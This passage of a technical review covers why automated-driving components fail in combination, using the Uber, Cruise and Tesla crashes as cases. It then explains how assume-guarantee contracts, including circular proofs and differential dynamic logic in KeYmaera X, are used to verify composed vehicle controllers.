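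A component can make errors without endangering the car. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) took 100 scenes that Pylot, a research driving platform, had completed without failure, and distorted the output of one component at a time. Shifting the predicted paths by up to 0.1 metres caused failures in about 1 per cent of runs, and shifting them by up to a metre did so in 45 per cent. For planned paths, the rate rose from 3 per cent at 0.1 metres to 31 per cent at half a metre. Other components often compensate for small errors, so a specification that forbids every error would be stricter than necessary.

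### Three crashes

On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car based on a Volvo killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the automated system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her previous movements at each switch, so it could not predict her path. It registered the danger about 1.2 seconds before the impact, but did not brake for the next second because Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking as a precaution against false alarms. Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber disabled it whenever the automated system was driving, and the human operator was looking at a phone.

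The pause and the disabling of Volvo's brakes both worked as Uber had specified. The classification failed, but the design was also at fault because it made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The pause made the impact much worse. When the car detected the danger, it was travelling at about 19 metres per second and was about 23 metres from the point of impact. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have cut the impact speed from about 17 metres per second to about 7. When Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on, the car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variants.

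"Interaction failure" describes only part of this crash, because the strict definition requires every component to meet its specification, and the classification did not. But there was no backup because of the way Uber combined the parts. Uber's software left the emergency to the operator for a second, and the Volvo component designed for such emergencies was not running. *Challenges in architecting fully automated driving* (Mohan, Törngren and colleagues, 2016) had described this type of design two years earlier. In one of its five ways of attaching a driving system to an existing vehicle, the developers may disable the vehicle's own assistance functions. The paper also noted that nearly all the prototypes it reviewed could count on a human to take over.

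In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its collision detection subsystem then misclassified the impact as a collision from the side, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023. In its notice to the US road safety regulator, it attributed the defect to the collision detection subsystem, which could make a car pull over when it should have stayed stopped.

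Pulling over after a minor side impact clears the lane, and the component that pulled the car over worked as its designers intended, but collision detection did not. By the strict definition, this was a fault in one component that spread to another, as in Apollo's missed overtake. However, the design let a single classification decide whether the car should move again. If Cruise had required the component that pulled the car over to check for a person underneath, that component would also have failed its specification.

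In the third crash, in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off a residential street at more than 70 miles per hour and killed a 76-year-old woman inside her house (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The National Transportation Safety Board found that he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator to full speed.

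The pedal overrides the software under a priority rule, like the one that lets a driver override lane centring by turning the wheel. By the Board's account, the rule worked as designed and no component failed. The crash would count as an interaction failure only if the designers had also required the car to resist full throttle towards a building. Without that requirement, it is a driver's error that the car's design permitted.

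### How often components fail together

The Cruise crash supports the common objection that most failures come from one faulty component and that engineers should concentrate on improving each component. Debugging research often makes the same assumption. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that current tools look for the single most likely cause of a failure. It agrees that several simultaneous causes are statistically unlikely, but calls the single-cause assumption a limitation because errors spread between components and different faults can produce the same crash.

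Wang and colleagues' counts suggest that failures with one clear source are less common, at least in simulation. They let two existing test generators search for collisions in Pylot for six hours each and checked whether perception, prediction, planning or control had erred. They could not trace the crash to exactly one component in 47 of 98 collisions (48 per cent) from one generator and 190 of 265 (72 per cent) from the other. Usually several components had erred, so these collisions are not interaction failures in the strict sense either. The same group would include any collision in which no component erred, but the published counts do not separate those cases. The percentages also depend on how large a deviation counts as an error and on the use of generators that deliberately look for collisions.

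Data from the road are even less informative, because regulators mostly record what the car did, not which component caused it. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes a US investigation into 16 crashes of cars using Avride's software. In August 2026, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because they might change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. A wrong prediction, a fault in the planner or a conflict between the two could each cause this behavior. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that regulators are examining whether a software fix worked, after Waymo's robotaxis continued to pass stopped school buses illegally. The fix may have been incomplete or changed the wrong component.

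Calculating a rate would require the number of crashes with this cause, which is not public, and the distance driven. Condon reports that the US regulator has opened 46 special investigations into crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance or self-driving software over the past decade. These are selected cases, so the share with a particular cause would not give a rate for all driving. Manufacturers can also withhold the cause of an individual crash. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports.

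## How does a proof from component contracts work, and when is it sound?

In the 300-metre bend, the steering controller could hold the lane only up to 30 metres per second, but no requirement kept the cruise controller within that limit. A contract expresses this kind of dependence formally as a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about a component's surroundings and G is what the component guarantees when A holds.

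*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) defines contracts using only sets. A behaviour is one complete history of all the variables in the model, such as the speed, steering angle and gap over a whole drive. A component is the set of behaviours it allows, and it places no limits on variables it does not control. A property is the set of behaviours that meet some criterion, and a component has the property if it is a subset of the property. When two components M₁ and M₂ run together, only the behaviours that both allow remain, so M₁ || M₂ is the intersection M₁ ∩ M₂.

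A component M implements the contract (A, G) if, in every environment that satisfies A, the combined behaviours lie in G. The largest such environment is A itself, so it is enough to check that M ∩ A ⊆ G. This is the same as M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A contains all behaviours outside A. Replacing G by G ∪ ¬A therefore changes neither the environments nor the implementations of the contract. The resulting contract, (A, G ∪ ¬A), is the saturated form of (A, G). Two contracts with the same environments and implementations have the same saturated form.

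One contract refines another if it accepts at least the same environments and allows no additional implementations. For saturated contracts, (A, G) refines (A′, G′) when A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′. A brake that works down to −30 degrees can replace one that works down to −20, as long as it stops the car in the same distance or less.

### Composing two contracts

Composition gives the contract of two components running together. Its assumption has to ensure that each component, together with the outside world, is an acceptable environment for the other. Let E be the behaviours that the outside world allows, and let both contracts be saturated. Component 1 may show any behaviour in G₁, so E ∩ G₁ must lie in A₂, which means E ⊆ A₂ ∪ ¬G₁. By the same argument, E ⊆ A₁ ∪ ¬G₂. The largest set that meets both conditions is (A₂ ∪ ¬G₁) ∩ (A₁ ∪ ¬G₂). Saturation puts ¬G₁ inside A₁ and ¬G₂ inside A₂, which simplifies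 the result to

C₁ || C₂ = ( (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂ )

The composed contract's guarantee is the intersection of the component guarantees. Its assumption is weaker than A₁ ∩ A₂ because it also includes behaviours in which a component breaks its own guarantee, since the environment is not responsible for those violations.

Suppose a cruise controller assumes nothing and guarantees v ≤ s + 1, where s is the set speed and v the actual speed, both in metres per second. The steering controller assumes v ≤ 30 and a bend radius of at least 300 metres, and guarantees that the car stays in its lane. The table applies the formula to four behaviours in a 300-metre bend, each at constant speed.

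| Set speed | Actual speed | In the composed assumption? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 29 | Yes | Both components' assumptions hold |
| 28 | 35 | Yes | The cruise controller has broken its guarantee |
| 33 | 33 | No | The cruise controller keeps its guarantee, but the steering controller's assumption fails |
| 33 | 29 | Yes | Both assumptions hold because the car happens to run slowly |

The composed assumption still contains v, which the driver and the road do not set directly, so a usable contract needs a condition on only the set speed s and the radius. This condition must ensure v ≤ 30 for every speed the cruise controller may choose, which requires s + 1 ≤ 30. The resulting contract guarantees that the car stays in its lane if s ≤ 29 and the radius is at least 300 metres. It is weaker than the exact composition because it guarantees nothing for the last row of the table, but every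 system that meets the exact contract also meets this one. Neither original contract limits the set speed, so the engineer finds the limit only by composing them, and can then see without a road test that a set speed of 33 violates it.

### When one component relies on the other

The simplest proof rule needs an intermediate property H. If M₁ has property P in every environment that satisfies H, and M₂ satisfies H, then M₁ || M₂ has P. In the example, M₁ is the steering controller, H is v ≤ 30, and M₂ is a cruise controller that does not accept set speeds above 29.

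*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves a version of this rule for communicating programs. Suppose the combined system had a run that violates P. M₂'s part of that run is a run of M₂, so H allows it. The same run would then violate P when M₁ runs with H, which contradicts the first premise. The rule is also complete, meaning that whenever the combined system satisfies P, some H can be used to prove it. M₂ itself always works as H, but the proof must then check the whole system. The rule saves work only if one can find a much simpler H, which Namjoshi and Trefler (2000) warn can be very difficult.

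### When each component relies on the other

The rule does not cover two components that depend on each other, such as the controllers of Xu and colleagues. The steering guarantee holds only within a range of speeds, and the cruise controller's braking calculation relies on limits to the car's sideways velocity and rate of turn. A circular rule for such pairs is not sound in general. If M₁ satisfies "P₂ implies P₁" and M₂ satisfies "P₁ implies P₂", it does not follow that M₁ || M₂ satisfies both P₁ and P₂.

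*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) tests this rule on two processes. The variables c and d both start at 0. One process repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. The rule works when P₁ is "c is always 0" and P₂ is "d is always 0". Each process keeps its variable at 0 if the other does, and together they keep both at 0. The rule fails when P₁ is "c eventually equals 1" and P₂ is "d eventually equals 1". If d eventually becomes 1 and stays there, the first process makes c equal to 1 as well, and the same holds the other way round. Both premises therefore look true, yet c and d remain 0 forever.

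Using the contract formula avoids this mistake if the contracts are saturated. The saturated guarantees are "P₁, or not P₂" and "P₂, or not P₁", and their intersection contains the runs in which both properties hold or neither does. It therefore includes the run in which both variables stay at 0, where neither property holds. The error comes from intersecting P₁ and P₂ themselves, as if each component guaranteed its property unconditionally.

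*Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice*, by Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues, reports circular reasoning of this kind in a simplified version of a real chip design. A requester and a responder each keep write confirmations and read data in a single two-place queue and handle them in order. The requester held the first half of a read with a confirmation behind it, and could not accept another confirmation until the second half of the read arrived. The responder had that other confirmation at the front of its queue and the second half of the read behind it, so neither unit could move. In the full model, a checker found that both "the requester eventually accepts each confirmation" and "the responder eventually sends the end of each read" fail. Both checks passed when the engineers checked each unit separately and assumed the other's property.

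Driving controllers could deadlock in the same way. A speed controller might open a gap only once the car begins to move over, while the steering controller moves the car over only once there is a gap.

### How induction over time breaks the circle

In *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, Misra and Chandy (1981) specified each process in a network by a pair of assertions. Jonsson and Tsay restate the condition precisely in *Assumption/Guarantee Specifications in Linear-Time Temporal Logic*. At every state of a run, a component must have kept its guarantee up to that state if its environment kept the assumption up to the preceding state. The guarantee must therefore hold in the initial state without relying on the assumption.

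With this stronger condition, the circular argument becomes an ordinary induction. Both guarantees hold in state 0. If both hold up to state n, then so do both assumptions, because each component's guarantee is the other's assumption. The condition then ensures that both guarantees hold up to state n + 1. Both guarantees therefore hold in every state.

The induction shows only that nothing goes wrong within any finite number of steps. This is enough for safety properties but not for liveness properties such as "eventually 1", which no finite part of a run can violate. Abadi and Lamport's Composition Theorem therefore requires the assumptions to follow from safety properties, although the guarantees may include liveness.

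The specification requires the guarantee M to last at least one step longer than the assumption E. The implication "E implies M" also allows runs in which the component breaks M first and the environment breaks E later. A component could make use of these extra runs only by predicting that its environment was about to fail, so the two forms have the same implementations. The one-step form gives simpler composition rules.

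The step of delay must exist in the components as well. Agarwal and colleagues describe a unit that computes two signals, f and g, from each other within a single clock cycle. Their check of "f is on" assumes that g is on and that g is off whenever f is off. These assumptions imply that f is on, whatever the circuit producing f does. The commercial tools they used gave no warning. A component avoids such loops if its output depends only on its stored state, not on its current input. Such a component is a Moore machine, and *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) builds its algebra of contracts for safety properties on these machines. A digital controller that computes each command from the previous sample has the required delay, but two controllers that exchange values instantaneously, as Hybrid Event-B permits, may not.

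A circular proof can handle "eventually" in two ways. McMillan's rule, as Agarwal and colleagues describe it, puts the properties in a fixed order. To prove a property at one moment, the engineer may assume all the properties at earlier moments, but at the same moment only those that come earlier in the order. When they tried this on the deadlocked chip, every possible proof contained a check that failed. The other way is to replace "eventually" with a deadline, which makes it a safety property. They gave the requester 8 clock cycles and varied the responder's deadline. At 9 cycles or fewer the responder's check failed, at 12 or more the requester's failed, and at 10 or 11 both did. Other requester deadlines gave similar results, so the deadlock could not go unnoticed.

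However, a failed circular proof does not mean the system is faulty. Maier (2003) proved in an abstract algebraic setting that circular reasoning is incomplete, so some correct systems have no such proof.

### Guarantees that are true but empty

A contract is consistent if at least one component can implement it, and compatible if at least one environment can satisfy its assumption. These definitions have to exclude the component with no behaviours. It would otherwise implement every contract, because the empty set is a subset of every property.

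A contract is useless if no environment can satisfy its assumption, because any component then implements it. Suppose one team designs lane centring for camera messages that arrive no more than 20 milliseconds apart, and another team assumes a network that delivers them at least 50 milliseconds apart. If an engineer combines both conditions into a single assumption A, then A is empty and ¬A contains every behaviour. The saturated guarantee therefore also contains every behaviour, so a controller that steers at random implements the contract. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) makes the same point about single states: a state that the assumption excludes satisfies the contract, and the contract guarantees nothing about it. Abadi and Lamport give an extreme example in which every assumption and every guarantee is "false". The premises of a simplified composition rule then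 all hold, and the rule would prove "false" of any system.

Checking that the set A is not empty can be too weak a test after composition. Suppose the cruise controller guarantees v ≥ 31 and the steering controller assumes v ≤ 30. By the formula, the composed assumption contains every behaviour with a speed below 31, because the cruise controller has broken its guarantee there. This set is not empty, but no road or set speed can produce one of these behaviours while the cruise controller works. The contracts are compatible only if some choice of the external inputs satisfies the steering controller's assumption for every speed the cruise controller may choose. Here no choice does, so the contracts are incompatible.

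Agarwal and colleagues show how an empty guarantee can hide a bug. One module sends packets to another, which stores up to eight and reports each packet it removes. A four-bit counter tracks how many are waiting. A bug made the receiver report a removal when the counter was at 0, which changed the counter to 15. To constrain the sender, the check of the receiver assumed that the counter never exceeds eight. The bug therefore violated the assumption one cycle later, and some tools discard runs that cannot continue without violating an assumption. Such a tool discards every run that contains the bug and reports the receiver as proved. The engineer can avoid this by assuming only that the sender sends nothing when the counter is at eight.

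### What a contract proof can miss

A correct contract proof covers every interaction between quantities that the contracts and the system requirement mention. If every component implements its contract and the composed contract refines the requirement, then every behaviour of the combined system in a permitted environment meets the requirement, even when it involves a sequence of events that no engineer thought of.

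The mode conflict between cruise control and lane centring is an example of a proof that fails. The requirement is that steering be active only while cruise control holds a set speed. The guarantees of the two published controllers allow a run in which the driver brakes and steering stays active, which violates the requirement. The refinement check therefore fails, with that run as the counterexample. If the engineer adds "cruise control holds a set speed" to the assumptions of lane centring, the cruise controller has to guarantee it for as long as steering is active. The cruise controller cannot do so because the driver may brake at any time, so the engineer has to change the design before the proof can succeed.

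The proof does not account for one controller affecting another through a quantity that no assumption mentions. In the bend, the tyres supply the grip for both braking and turning, but neither of the example contracts contains a variable for grip. Suppose a slippery road allows a total acceleration of 3.3 metres per second squared, and the car brakes at 2 while it enters the bend at 30 metres per second. That leaves √(3.3² − 2²) ≈ 2.6 for turning, but the bend requires 3. The car drifts out of its lane although s, v and the radius all satisfy the composed assumption. The reasoning from the contracts to the whole car is still valid, but it relies on the false premise that the real steering controller implements its contract. The engineer checked that premise in a model where grip could not run out.

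The mistake is common in other engineered systems. Incer and colleagues quote an assessment that almost all integration failures occur at interfaces, mainly because the specifications there are incomplete, inconsistent or misunderstood.

Contracts that distinguish inputs from outputs expose some hidden channels. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a software tool that composes two contracts only if they share no outputs. Cruise control and emergency braking both send brake commands, so Pacti would not compose them. The engineer has to add a component that receives both commands and decides which one reaches the brakes, and this component also needs a contract. The integration component that Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested had no contract. Pacti also will not compose two components if each makes an assumption about an input that the other supplies. This restriction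 rules out unsound circular proofs, along with some valid ones.

### Where assumptions come from

Engineers write many assumptions by hand, with no settled way to begin. According to Agarwal and colleagues, some start with as few as possible to avoid hiding bugs, while others start with strong ones because weak assumptions produce many false alarms that take up designers' time. Writing assumptions for neighbouring units can also reveal undocumented agreements between their designers.

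Programs can also infer assumptions. In learning-based methods for the non-circular rule, a program proposes an assumption H and a model checker tests both premises. Each failed test either exposes a real fault or helps correct the next proposal. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), a paper on network routing software, lists such methods. Its own assumptions include the time t as an ordinary variable, so an engineer does not need to put the components in a fixed order to avoid circular reasoning.

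From the contract of one component and the requirement on the whole system, an engineer can calculate the contract that the missing component must satisfy, called the quotient. If the car must stay in its lane in every bend of at least 300 metres, and the steering contract is the one above, the quotient is "keep v ≤ 30 whenever the radius is at least 300 metres". A cruise controller that accepts any set speed does not refine this contract.

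Until recently, Pacti could compute compositions and quotients only for contracts without a notion of time. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extended it to contracts that combine a starting condition, conditions that always hold and conditions that hold again and again. The difficult step is eliminating internal variables, such as v in the cruise example, because the program now has to do this over whole histories. The method looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, and its result is always sound but may be stricter than necessary. In tests on random problems, 16,000 checks found no unsound result. When the program had to find a sufficient condition, it found the weakest one in 35.3 per cent of the non-trivial cases.

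They applied the method to a simplified emergency braking system, in which a supervisor chooses a speed command from the distance d to an obstacle and a second component makes the vehicle follow it. The model treats the road as clear when d is above 15 metres, and the supervisor may then command any speed from d/10 to d/5 metres per second. The vehicle component assumes that commands in the moving mode are at least 2 metres per second, but at 18 metres the supervisor may command 1.8. Pacti derived the condition needed to prevent this, which is in neither contract: d must be at least 20 metres whenever the road is clear.

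Together with the supervisor's own assumptions, this condition excludes every distance between 15 and 20 metres. That cannot be guaranteed on a real road, since a car that closes in on an obstacle usually passes through the whole range. The composed contract is formally compatible, but an engineer would have to change one of the components before using it. Most of the numbers in the example are illustrative. The calculation, including a quotient, took about a second, but the method can become slow as the number of internal variables grows. In one family of test problems with yes-or-no variables, eliminating two variables took 0.06 seconds, six took 27 seconds, and eight took more than ten minutes.

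Engineers can also work in the opposite direction, splitting a requirement on the whole system into contracts. Each group of components then has its own requirement and makes assumptions about its neighbours. Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, prove that such a split is correct exactly when two conditions hold. First, every behaviour that meets a group's requirement must also satisfy what its neighbours assume about it. Second, the assumptions must not form a cycle. An assumption counts towards a cycle only if the neighbour is physically able to violate it, so assuming that a pump stays below its maximum voltage does not count. If either condition fails, there are behaviours in which every group meets its contract but the system violates its requirement.

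Kanno and colleagues simulated twelve pumps in a ring, each of which also fills one of its neighbour's water tanks. A group of pumps plans together and must allow for the worst that pumps outside it may do. When the pumps planned alone or in equal groups of four, some groups could not guarantee their water levels. Equal groups of six succeeded, and so did four smaller groups whose boundaries the researchers placed next to pumps with looser requirements. So whether a contract proof exists can depend on where an engineer divides the system, even if the system and its requirement stay the same.

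This criterion rules out separate contracts for cruise control and steering of the kind that Xu and colleagues' pair needs. The cruise controller can exceed the speed that steering assumes, and the steering controller can exceed the rate of turn that cruise control assumes, so the assumptions form a cycle. An engineer can treat the two as one component, or require each to keep its guarantee slightly longer than its assumption holds. Kanno and colleagues note that Saoud, Girard and Fribourg have given a condition of the second kind for systems that move continuously instead of in steps.

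## How are contracts proved for controllers that move a physical car?

A component M implements a contract (A, G) if M ∩ A lies inside G. When M includes a moving car, these sets contain infinitely many histories of continuous motion, so no program can check them one by one. In *A Component-based Approach to Hybrid Systems Safety Verification* (2016), Müller, Mitsch and colleagues turn each contract into a formula that an engineer can prove in KeYmaera X. They also prove a theorem that extends these results to the composed system.

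### Controllers as programs

Differential dynamic logic describes a controller and the car it moves as a single hybrid program, built from these statements:

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | Sets x to the value of e |
| x := * | Sets x to an arbitrary real number |
| ?P | Continues if P is true, otherwise discards the run |
| {x′ = f & H} | Changes x at the rate f for any length of time, including zero, while H stays true |
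| α; β | Runs α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Runs either α or β |
| α* | Repeats α any number of times, including zero |

The program x := *; ?(0 ≤ x ≤ 30) gives x an arbitrary value from 0 to 30, because the test discards every other value. Modellers use this pattern for values they cannot control or do not want to specify, such as a sensor reading or another component's output. The formula [α]φ is true when φ holds after every run of α that is not discarded.

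To prove [α*]φ, the engineer supplies an invariant that implies φ. The proof then covers a drive of any length. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves in this way that a highway car with a neural controller avoids collisions.

### A cruise controller in two components

In the framework of Müller and colleagues, a component is a pair (ctrl, plant). The program ctrl makes the discrete decisions, and plant contains the differential equations. An interface lists the component's input and output ports and gives a condition for each, such as a range of permitted speeds. The component may read its input ports but never write to them. Its contract is the formula

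t = 0 ∧ φ → [(in; ctrl; {t′ = 1, plant})*](ψ ∧ Π)

Here t is a clock, φ describes the initial state, ψ is the safety property and Π combines the conditions on all the outputs. The program `in` gives every input an arbitrary value that meets its condition. The input conditions therefore serve as the assumption A, and ψ and Π form the guarantee G.

One example is a cruise control system that must keep the speed v between 0 and a maximum V. It has two components, a controller that chooses a target speed w and an actuator that brings the car to that speed. The constant ε is the longest time between two control steps, and δ limits how far the target may be from the current speed.

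| | Cruise controller | Actuator |
|---|---|---|
| Input and its condition | Speed v, with 0 ≤ v ≤ V | Target w, with 0 ≤ w ≤ V |
| Control step | Picks any w from 0 to V that is within δ of v | Sets the acceleration to (w − v)/ε |
| Motion | None | v changes at the chosen acceleration for at most ε seconds |
| Output and its condition | Target w, with 0 ≤ w ≤ V | Speed v, with 0 ≤ v ≤ V |

The actuator meets its contract because the speed never leaves the range from 0 to V. After s seconds the speed is v + (w − v)·s/ε, which lies between v and w because s is at most ε, and both v and w are in that range. The proof treats V and ε as symbols, so it covers every choice of values. It also holds for any target in the range, however the cruise controller chooses it.

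To connect the components, the engineer replaces the arbitrary value at each input with another component's output. The actuator's input becomes the controller's target speed, and the controller's input becomes the actuator's speed. The compatibility check requires each output condition to imply the condition on the input it feeds. A controller that outputs targets from 0 to 70 is compatible with an actuator that accepts 0 to 100. If the ranges are swapped, the check fails because the controller might output 85. The 300-metre bend from the earlier examples fails in the same way if the cruise component guarantees only v ≤ 33 and the steering component requires v ≤ 30.

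The check contains no differential equations, however complicated the components are. If the engineer swaps in a cruise controller that takes its target from the driver, they need to check only the new component and its connections, and the actuator's proof remains valid.

### Why the composed system is safe

The composition theorem applies to two components that meet their contracts and whose connected ports are compatible. If the composed system starts in a state that satisfies both initial conditions, it always satisfies both safety properties and both sets of output conditions. An analogous theorem holds for n components.

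The components' proofs carry over to the composed system because any run of that system, restricted to one component's variables, is a run that the component's own proof already covers. Suppose both guarantees hold at the start of a pass through the loop. The actuator reads its target from the controller's output, which satisfies 0 ≤ w ≤ V. By the compatibility check, the target also meets the actuator's input condition, and the actuator's proof covers every such value. The controller cannot affect the actuator in any other way, because they otherwise share only constants and the clock, which neither may change. While the car moves, the equations of both components run for the same length of time, and each component's proof covers every permitted length. Both guarantees therefore hold at the end of the pass, and the same argument applies to the next one.

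The two components rely on each other, but the proof uses induction over time, like the one for circular contracts, and each step of the induction is one pass.

Within a pass, the controllers run one after another in an order the engineer usually does not know, so the model allows every order. With n components there are n! orders, or 3,628,800 for ten components. A direct proof would have to treat each order separately, and according to Müller and colleagues, earlier case studies avoided this by choosing a single order. The composition theorem covers all n! orders because its proof does not depend on the order. The actuator may read a target from this pass or the previous one, and both satisfy the condition on the port. A new target satisfies it even before the car has moved, because the motion may last zero seconds and the contract must also hold after such a run.

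The order in which the controller and actuator run still affects properties that the contracts leave out. Müller and colleagues keep the target speed within δ of the current speed so that the acceleration never exceeds δ/ε, which is 2 metres per second squared when δ is 0.2 metres per second and ε is 0.1 seconds. This limit holds if the controller runs first, but the initial conditions allow any starting speed from 0 to V and set the first target to 0. If the car starts at 30 metres per second and the actuator runs first, it reads the target of 0 and sets an acceleration of −300 metres per second squared, about 30 times gravity. The theorem is still correct, because the speed drops to 0 within a tenth of a second and never leaves its range. It does not cover the acceleration limit, which is in neither contract.

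The engineer cannot add this limit to the actuator's input condition, because the limit relates the target to the current speed. In the 2016 framework, a port's condition may refer only to that port and global constants.

### Interactions that the theorem excludes

Müller and colleagues state several restrictions, and each rules out interactions that occur in real cars.

The proofs assume that communication is exact and instantaneous. Each input takes the current value of the connected output, which excludes a radar reading that is half a metre off or a brake message that arrives late. An engineer can allow for measurement error by letting the input take any value within a margin of the output. The compatibility check must then cover this wider range, so a controller that accepts speeds only up to V is no longer compatible with a sensor that may report slightly more. To account for delays,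 an engineer can add a component that represents the network. Each output also feeds only one input, so a speed sensor that serves both cruise control and steering needs two outputs.

Components may not be physically entangled: the differential equations of one may not contain variables that change continuously in another. Two robots may drive around the same room, for example, but they may not push each other. This rules out modelling cruise control and lane centring as separate components with their real physics, because how fast the steering turns the car depends on its speed, which is a variable of the cruise control component. The steering component can read the speed at a port, but its equations hold that reading fixed until the next control step, while the car's real speed changes.

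Components also cannot synchronise. They can read each other's outputs, but they cannot wait for each other or agree on a joint action, as two cars might when one opens a gap for the other to merge. This matters for the two published controllers, where steering should be active only while cruise control holds a set speed. Suppose an engineer models each controller as a component and lets lane centring read the cruise mode at every pass. The engineer could then prove that lane centring switches off unless the mode it has read is one that holds a set speed, and by the theorem this property would also hold for the composed system.

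Suppose the driver brakes during a pass in which lane centring runs first. Lane centring reads that cruise control is holding a set speed, so it keeps steering, and then cruise control switches off. Until the next pass, lane centring steers without a set speed. The proved property is still true because it refers to lane centring's own copy of the cruise control mode, which is out of date. An engineer who mistakes the copy for the actual mode would conclude that lane centring can never steer without a set speed.

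Finally, a port condition cannot refer to how much a value has changed since the last reading. A contract can require the car ahead to stay within a fixed stretch of road, but it cannot limit that car to moving at most 3 metres between two radar readings. Following another car safely depends on limits of this kind.

### Contracts on change and delay

*Change and Delay Contracts for Hybrid System Component Verification* (Müller, Mitsch and colleagues, 2017) removes the restriction on port conditions. Each such port also stores its previous value. A change contract limits the difference between the two values, and a delay contract makes that limit depend on the elapsed time.

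The main example is a robot that a person steers by remote control while an obstacle moves around it. The remote control's contract guarantees that successive speed commands differ by at most D. The obstacle's contract guarantees that |p − p⁻| ≤ S·(t − t⁻), where p and p⁻ are its positions at the current and previous readings, t and t⁻ are the times of those readings, and S is its top speed. For example, a person walking at up to 2 metres per second moves at most 0.2 metres between readings taken 0.1 seconds apart. The robot stops if its distance to the obstacle is no longer safe. If the contracts gave only a fixed range for each value, a proof could show only that the robot avoids obstacles that stay in a separate area. A similar contract for cruise control limits how much the speed and position of the car ahead can change between readings.

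These contracts require a change in the loop. Components must read their inputs at the end of a pass instead of at the start, because the length of the motion is not known until then. Their copies of the inputs are therefore up to date when the safety property has to hold. This makes the lane-centring contract above unprovable, because the new reading may show that cruise control is off while steering is still active. The engineer thus learns of the conflict and can either let steering continue for up to one control cycle after the driver brakes, or put both controllers' responses to the brake pedal in one component.

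Delay contracts also help with the bend. The steering component can assume that the speed differs from the last reading by at most the maximum braking deceleration multiplied by the time since that reading. For braking at 8 metres per second squared and a cycle of 0.03 seconds, that is 0.24 metres per second. The engineer could then let the heading in the steering model change at any rate that these speeds allow, which over-approximates the real, coupled motion.

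Here the theorem also requires a component's outputs to satisfy their conditions after its control step and motion, before it reads new inputs. Müller and colleagues wrote the proof steps as a tactic, a script that KeYmaera X runs to build a proof of the particular system from the prover's axioms. An error in the tactic could make a proof fail, but could not make KeYmaera X accept a false theorem. The approach saved computing time in three of their four case studies.

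### Adding components one at a time

The 2016 composition is not associative. If an engineer composes two components and then adds a third, the pair runs as a block, which leaves only four of the six possible orders. *Parallel Composition and Modular Verification of Computer Controlled Systems* (Lunel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2019) uses an associative operator. At each step of its loop, either one controller acts or the physical system moves, so there is no fixed pass in which every controller runs once. The order and grouping of the components therefore don't matter, and engineers can build a system one component at a time.

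The contracts have to state the timing explicitly. Reactivity is the longest time between two consecutive runs of a controller, and controllability is the longest time the physical system stays safe without one. The composition is safe only if the reactivity does not exceed the controllability. In one example, two controllers have reactivities of 0.05 and 0.02 seconds. Their combined reactivity is the larger of the two, 0.05 seconds, on separate processors, but the sum, 0.07 seconds, on a shared processor. If a vehicle stayed safe without control for only 0.06 seconds, the controllers would be safe on separate processors but not on a shared one.

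Lunel and colleagues also handle the difference between what a controller last measured and what is true now, using a composition invariant that the engineer supplies to link the two. For a water tank, the invariant is that the true level equals the last measured level plus the net inflow times the time since the measurement. For a car, it could link the true gap to the last radar reading and the relative speed. The proof then shows that every step preserves all the assumptions, all the guarantees and this invariant together. A controller's step preserves the controller's guarantee by its contract, and it preserves the physical system's guarantee because it changes none of the variables in that guarantee. The assumptions then follow from the compatibility of the contracts. The same reasoning applies to motion, provided the reactivity is short enough.

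Another line of work covers components that exchange messages. *Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs* (2023) extends the logic to communicating programs that run in parallel in a common global time. Its formulas can contain an assumption about the messages a program receives and a commitment about those it sends, so a proof about one program does not need the details of the other. *Complete Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs* (2024) shows that the proof rules are complete in principle, because they reduce every question about parallel hybrid systems to the underlying logic. Reasoning about several such systems in parallel is therefore, in theory, exactly as hard as reasoning about one. The result does not predict how long a particular proof will take.

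### Contracts for roads and whole vehicles

Contracts can also describe units larger than one car's controllers. *Verified Traffic Networks* (Müller, Mitsch and Platzer, 2015) gave parts of a road network contracts with conditions on traffic flow. Checking the whole network then required only simple arithmetic where the parts connect.

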